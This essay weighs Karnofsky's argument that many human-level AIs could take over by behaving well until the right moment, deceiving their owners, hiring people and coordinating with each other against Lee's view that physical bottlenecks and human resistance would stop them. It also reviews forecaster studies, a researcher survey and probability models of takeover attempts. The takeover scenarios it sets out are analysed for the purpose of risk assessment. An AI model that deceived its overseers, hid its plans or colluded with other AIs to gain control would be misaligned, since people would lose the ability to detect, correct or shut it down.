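Waiting also becomes harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose a million copies share a hostile goal, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of acting too soon because of a bug, an odd prompt or a bad guess about its chances. The probability that none of them gives the plan away is about 37% over one year and about 5% over three. With 300 million copies, as Karnofsky originally imagined, there would be about 300 premature attempts a year. He could answer that people would treat these as isolated faults, as he expects them to treat the scattered incidents. In that case the plan would survive because people explained the incidents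 away, even though the AIs had failed to hide.

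## Whether the two arguments answer each other

Lee writes mostly about experiments and factories, and Karnofsky mostly about numbers, goals and patience. People who debate these arguments often think they are contradicting each other when they are defending different claims. The comments under Lee's essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* show how this happens. The essay seems to date from late 2023, since the commenters treat DALL-E 3 as new and GPT-5 as still to come.

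### A million copies and a rocket

Lee argued that AI developers would run short of training data, because much of what an AI would need to know is in people's heads and in private databases. One reader at Understanding AI was willing to accept this. Even if AI levelled off at about human ability, the reader wrote, millions of tireless copies could divide up the work towards a shared goal, earn money and pay people to do physical tasks for them. The reader thought a takeover would still be possible with many companies running well-behaved AIs at the same time.

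Lee replied that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. This is a good defense of L2, the premise about physical bottlenecks, but it doesn't answer the reader, who was arguing for R2 and part of R4. In the reader's scenario, the AIs hire people and don't need a new rocket.

Another reader then addressed the rocket example but not the hired hands. The reader said engineers run physical tests only because they lack the computing power to simulate everything. Lee replied that nobody will ever simulate a launch down to the atom, so every simulation leaves things out, and only a test shows whether it left out something important. Lee added that a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specifications, so the real rocket could fail even though the simulated one flew. The reader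 answered that an AI with some way of acting on the world could inspect the part, and that skyscrapers are built correctly the first time without prototypes that collapse. The reader also asked why planning couldn't cut the number of tests to zero if it can cut it to one.

Inspecting a part is a physical test too, and skyscrapers need few tests because people have already tested steel, concrete and soil extensively. So the example supports the reader on anything close to existing technology and Lee on anything new. An AI that wanted a slightly better drone could rely on past tests as skyscraper engineers do, but it would need many new tests to build self-copying machines.

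The same reader later made the better point that a superintelligence can do some testing and still outmanoeuvre people, provided it runs few enough tests quickly enough. On this view, L2 protects people only if the AI's testing and building take longer than people need to notice and respond, whether or not some testing is always necessary.

By this point the conversation had returned to superintelligence, which the reader who began it had been willing to leave out. Lee had answered an argument about numbers with one about hardware, and the reply to him was about superior intelligence. Another comment did return to something like the original scenario. It said that any AI would face competition from other AIs that people directed, and that nobody can persuade a stranger who refuses to listen. Those are objections to R3 and R4, and neither concerns rockets.

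In the discussion of Karnofsky's essay under another of Lee's articles at Understanding AI, the reader who had described hijacked warehouses and misdirected drivers changed the conclusion rather than the premises. The reader said the answer depended on what Lee meant by taking over the world, and that an AI that never rounded anyone up could still make it harder for certain people to vote or get to meetings. Lee replied that unpredictable effects on politics are "a very different claim" from human extinction. He was right, though the reader thought such effects would be bad enough. They would also fall short of a takeover, which requires lasting control.

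### Premise by premise

Karnofsky's essay came out three years before Lee's review, so he was not answering Lee's exact words, but his position on each of the sceptic's premises is fairly clear.

| Sceptic's premise | Karnofsky's position | What he relies on |
|---|---|---|
| L1. The AI lacks physical means at the start | Accepts it | Nothing further |
| L2. Physical bottlenecks slow it down | Does not dispute it | Patience (R4) |
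| L3. Those who hold the resources will keep them | Denies it | Trade, deception and owners who put AIs in charge (R4) |
| L4. People will notice and resist, with help from other AIs | Denies both parts | Good behaviour until the right moment (R4) and coordination among AIs (R3) |

Karnofsky's argument does the least to answer L2, because it changes only who works through the bottlenecks. If people build the robots for their own reasons, testing and construction still take years, but nobody resists during that time.

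Karnofsky's argument depends most on his denial of L4, which is also the step he supports least. If an AI behaves well, people have nothing to notice, but that does not explain why their other AIs would keep quiet. Their silence would require most AIs to be hostile to people and loyal to each other, so his ability premise depends partly on the motive premise.

Lee accepts more of R1 to R5 than the tone of the debate suggests. He told Cotra he would not be surprised if the mental abilities for a self-sufficient AI arrived within ten years, which is close to accepting R1. He granted R2 for the sake of argument when he imagined an AI with a million virtual workers. He agrees that developers cannot make models follow instructions predictably, which is half of R3, but he expects AIs with different goals to check each other. On R4, he denies that an AI could build an army in secret but agrees that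 people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything. He therefore has little left to dispute in R5.

The two arguments still differ on whether AIs from different makers would side with each other and whether people will hand the machines over to AIs. Experiments on yeast or robot arms cannot settle either question, and a reader completely convinced by Lee on rockets could still not know which argument is right.

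### The reply against each version of the sceptic's claim

The sceptic's claim comes in three strengths: AI takeover will never happen, it will not happen for decades, or it will not happen quickly. It is roughly right that Karnofsky's reply defeats the first, weakens the second and leaves the third untouched, but each part of that assessment needs correcting.

Karnofsky gives no reason to expect a takeover within months of the first superintelligence. But Lee's claim measures time from the arrival of superintelligence, and the bottlenecks might already have been overcome by then. Suppose human-level AIs had helped people build robots, power stations and automated weapons for fifteen years, and a superintelligence appeared in the sixteenth. It would only have to take control of existing industry, not build its own. The claim that no takeover will be quick is strongest while the world still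 runs mostly on human labour. It is also stronger if superintelligence follows soon after human-level AI, because there would be less time to build the machines it would want.

Karnofsky offers no dates to counter the claim "not for decades", and a story about patient AIs is compatible with their waiting until 2070. Other people's estimates of how fast automated industry could grow do more to weaken the claim. By Binder's estimate, an economy could double about once a year when robots can do all the work, but he doesn't say when that will be. Karnofsky's argument does affect when the delay starts. It would start with the plot if an AI had to build its forces against resistance, but if people build them willingly, it started when the first factory was automated, and some of it has already passed. An AI might also not need robots that can do everything, since Cotra and Lee agree that it could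 run a society through willing human workers well before such robots exist.

One commenter at Understanding AI thought that Lee treated a delay of several years as if it were safety. The commenter compared this to an intelligence analyst who uncovers a foreign plan to invade and tells the president to relax because the enemy needs a few years to build its factories. The comparison is a fair argument for preparing, but it doesn't show that the delay will be as short as the five to fifteen years the commenter suggested. It also supports Lee's case, because a country that learns of an invasion years ahead usually tries to stop it.

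Physical bottlenecks give little support to the claim that AI will never take over, so a sceptic has to base that claim on institutions. If every capable country kept AI away from weapons and power stations indefinitely, the sceptic would be right even if AIs were hostile. Karnofsky gives reasons to think people won't do this, chiefly that they benefit from handing over control. These reasons concern human behaviour, so physics neither supports nor undermines them.

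### What the reply gives up

Lee argues against the claim that a superintelligence would invent its way to power within months. Karnofsky does not defend that claim, so a sceptic can fairly say that his essay does not answer Lee's argument about how fast anyone can do biology. But the essay gives a separate argument that AI could take power, and that argument could hold even if Lee is right.

The second route has a weakness that its supporters don't always mention. People who expect a superintelligence to win often compare it with a chess champion. The same commenter at Understanding AI could not predict how Magnus Carlsen would win a game between them but was sure that he would. Lee similarly conceded that a superintelligence might think of something he couldn't. This reasoning doesn't apply to human-level AI, which by definition has only the skills of a capable person. If thousands of capable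 people have tried to describe how such AIs would win and every version has a gap, that counts against the argument. Huge numbers and fast thinking might close the gap, but somebody should be able to explain how.

Human-level AIs would also have to cooperate with each other, because no one copy can do much, and keep their plan going for years. A sufficiently powerful superintelligence might not need to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only one AI that is capable enough. Karnofsky's argument assumes less intelligent AIs, but it has to assume more about their loyalty to each other.

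He does include new technology in one version of his story, where the AIs use their headquarters to "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization". Lee said at Understanding AI that he "just couldn't get over" this part. Lee has a point, because AIs with human skills would have to develop weapons through human-style testing, and L2 would then apply in full. The version in which AIs already operate the existing weapons avoids this problem, and Lee agrees that people would be in trouble in that case.

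Other writers still make the claim that Karnofsky set aside. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra as expecting a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology a year or two after they start inventing new technology on their own. The two views are compatible, since a superintelligence could also be patient. But someone who appeals to patience when asked about factories, and to superhuman cunning when asked about detection, is assuming a patient superintelligence and can no longer claim that human-level skill would be enough.

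### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, to find out why informed people disagree so much about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

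The participants had eight weeks, in which the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They read background material, which for the sceptics included a series of essays by Karnofsky, and argued on a private forum. They also met in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years.

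The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI from policymakers and the public. Each side could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did, so misunderstanding does not explain why the estimates moved so little.

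The definition of catastrophe matters a great deal here, because a takeover that left most people alive under AI rule would not count. Several of the sceptics' physical arguments were about how hard it is to kill everyone. One was based on Iqaluit, a Canadian town of nearly 10,000 people that can't be reached by road, and another on the millions of people in Papua New Guinea who live by subsistence farming. These are good reasons to expect survivors, but they give no reason to expect the survivors to be in charge, since an AI could control the world's industry while ignoring places like Iqaluit.

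The two groups' estimates were closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about other outcomes and longer periods. This table gives the median chance each group assigned to AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

| Period | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
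| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. The groups' forecasts are much closer for the whole thousand years than for this century. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed on when AI would replace humans as the main force that decides what happens, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the 11 sceptics answered that it never would.

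So most of these sceptics said "not for a very long time", and only a minority said "never". Their reasons were close to Lee's. They thought that there would be a long tail of jobs AI could not do, that AI would gain physical skill later than mental skill, and that it would need physical skill to accumulate resources. A worried participant answered that an AI could act through people it bribed or blackmailed, which is Karnofsky's point about human allies.

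Sceptics sometimes held more than one version of the claim at once. In a recorded call, a worried participant whom the report calls Wesley asked a sceptic called Blake whether he thought far more capable AI would arrive and turn out fine, or that it would be terrible but was unlikely this century. Blake didn't rule out either, and Wesley could not see how that led to an estimate of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for the many outcomes nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why nearly all of those should be good for people. Lee's readers might have asked Lee something similar, since the two doubts call for different evidence.

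### What would have changed their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's estimates. One was a robot that could assemble a detailed one-eighth-scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. If AI's lack of physical skill were the sceptics' main reason for doubt, this should have worried them. But nine of the 11 said it would make no difference, and one of those nine thought it was 75% likely to happen. Four of the five worried participants who answered said it would make them more worried. The sceptics may have thought the test too easy, since one such robot is a long way from an industry of robots.

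The sceptics reacted more strongly to a question about behaviour, namely whether evaluators at the organisation now called METR, or a similar group, would conclude that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild". If the evaluators did conclude this, nine of the 11 sceptics would have raised their estimates, and the median would have gone from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave this only a 1% chance by 2030. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gained access to private systems, but as METR understands it, they were trying to get good scores, not to survive.

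Even learning the answer to this question, one of the best the project found, would narrow the typical pair's gap by only about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the worried person would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. The gap would shrink only if nobody had found them by 2030.

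The participants also disagreed about rapid economic growth. The median worried participant gave a 43% chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 said that such growth would raise the chance of catastrophe, eight that it would lower it and four that it would make no difference. Some thought it would prove that people could control powerful AI, while others thought that AI able to produce it would be dangerous. A sceptic who became convinced that industry could double every year could therefore remain a sceptic.

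The study's 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how common either view is. It is also more than three years old, and AI has improved greatly since. Still, it shows that thoughtful people can spend dozens of hours on these arguments and understand them without being persuaded.

### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Another explanation for the disagreement is that many AI researchers have never encountered the arguments for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who work on AI and received 111 responses, mostly from academics. About ten of the respondents (9%) were AI safety researchers. Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one see AI as a tool they can control, and tend to agree that the risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".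 People in the other expect advanced AI to act for itself and develop a drive for self-preservation.

Overall, 35% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, and 51% thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

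Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. That may be true of some respondents, but his own evidence is mixed, since their opinions barely moved after he gave them short readings about AI risk. The sceptical forecasters are stronger evidence against his suggestion, because they spent far longer with the arguments and could repeat them accurately. People may also learn the vocabulary of AI risk because they are already worried about it.

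Field's survey contains nothing about factories, energy or experiments, and its closest statement to Lee's argument is the one about switching AIs off. Field built his nine statements from the most common objections in 42 interviews with AI researchers, so the omission suggests that most researchers who dismiss the risk do not have physical limits in mind. They tend to doubt the motive premise or to doubt that the relevant kind of AI is coming soon, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to worry about. Lee is unusual in accepting most of the premises that Field's sceptics reject.

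*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* are about as far apart as any two works in the debate on how fast AI will change the world. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint statement that compares the two views. Kokotajlo and the other *AI 2027* forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a decade, perhaps with superintelligence and nanofactories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual economic growth like that from earlier technologies.

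According to an AI-generated abstract, which deserves only moderate trust, Kapoor and the others agree in their statement that alignment is unsolved, that safety cannot depend on training alone, and that AI should be prevented from controlling critical systems autonomously. This last restriction is very close to Lee's proposal, and it would directly obstruct the scenario Karnofsky considers most likely. If the abstract is accurate, people who disagree completely about how soon physical limits will stop constraining AI still agree on which systems to keep it away from in the meantime.

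### Putting ability and motive into one sum

Public estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity run from 0%, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes to LeCun, through about 50% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. A single number like this hides where a person's doubts lie. The paper therefore divides the probability into four components and gives scenarios that reproduce the experts' figures. For takeover, the simplest version has two parts:

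P(takeover) = P(AIs try) × P(they succeed, if they try)

Suppose one person thinks AIs are 80% likely to try to take over but have only a 1% chance of succeeding if they try, and another thinks they are 1% likely to try but have an 80% chance of succeeding. Both estimate the risk at 0.8%. The first should mainly want people to keep control of factories and weapons, and the second should mainly want developers to keep getting the training right. Lee is closer to the first and LeCun to the second, although LeCun also thinks that physics would limit a hostile machine.

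An AI's chance of success affects whether it attempts a takeover, and the goals of other AIs affect its chance of success. So it is a mistake to estimate that chance from factories alone and multiply it by a separate estimate of motive.

The forecasters disagreed about a longer version of the same sum. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and the worried group said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Both can be correct. Suppose a takeover attempt has to pass through k steps, each with a chance s of going the AI's way, and that there are n independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

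1 − (1 − sᵏ)ⁿ

If an attempt requires six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds 1.6% of the time. Twenty such attempts give a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. If each step has a 90% chance, a single attempt succeeds 53% of the time. The sceptics considered the steps within one attempt, while the worried group considered everything people would have to get right across all attempts.

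Real attempts would not be independent. One sceptic compared humanity to an immune system that responds to the first signs of harm, so that each failure makes the next attempt harder. On that view, twenty attempts are much less dangerous than the formula implies. The steps within an attempt are also connected, because an AI that could deceive its owners at one stage could probably do it at the next, so a long chain of steps is less reassuring than multiplying their separate probabilities would suggest. In Karnofsky's story, people do most of the building, which shortens the chain, but the AIs get only a few attempts because a failure would reveal them.

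### Timing a stated workforce

Part of the disagreement could become a matter of calculation. Epoch AI argues that people who debate the future of AI have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that some researchers pick one technology, define it precisely, and estimate how long AIs would need to develop it. The researchers would state their assumptions, including how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they can use. Epoch AI suggests starting with AIs that can replace remote workers and need one H100 chip each, which is very close to Karnofsky's human-level AI.

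The paper argues that forecasts of economic growth are a poor substitute, because a hundredfold increase in output would not show whether AIs could make a new weapon. It also treats Forethought's comparisons with fruit flies as weak evidence. The only published example it identifies is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system.

A simple version of the calculation shows what such an estimate could reveal. Let W be the thinking a project requires, in worker-years, N the number of AIs, R the number of experiments that have to happen in sequence and d the length of each in years. If the thinking divides up perfectly and does not overlap with the experiments, the time is

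T = W / N + R × d

This table assumes a project that needs a million worker-years of thought and 50 rounds of experiments. The numbers are invented.

| AIs at human speed | Rounds of 30 days | Rounds of 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14.1 years | 10.4 years |
| 1 million | 5.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 10 million | 4.2 years | 0.5 years |
| 1 billion | 4.1 years | 0.4 years |

With 100,000 AIs, thinking takes up most of the project's time, so adding copies helps, as Karnofsky's supporters would expect. Beyond about ten million, extra copies save almost no time, and Lee is right that only faster or fewer experiments can shorten the project. Each round took between ten days and a month in the laboratory projects described earlier. Three-day rounds would need better equipment, which somebody would have to build.

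Epoch AI expects the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence, and replies that nobody needs to, because if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop molecular nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. The reverse does not follow. If the human-level AIs would need 60 years, a superintelligence might still find a faster way, and Yudkowsky and Soares could still believe that it would. But they would then have to say what the superintelligence would do differently, which would make their argument much easier to check.

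Epoch AI also expects the objection that this kind of forecasting doesn't work. It cites two successes: Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases and that the failures might look much worse. One such failure is the diamond factories that Freitas and Merkle hoped to have by 2030. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that rockets could reach space, not when they would, and the dispute over decades is about timing.

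Such a calculation assumes that people let the AIs work, so that suppliers deliver, the power stays on and nobody asks what the project is for. Those conditions fit a government programme or a company much better than a conspiracy, so the result would be a minimum for hostile AIs working alone. Researchers could repeat the estimate for a workforce that has to hide, with fewer laboratories and more time between rounds. If a project takes four years in the open and forty in secret, then Lee is right about secret armies, and Karnofsky's AIs would have to get people to want the project too.
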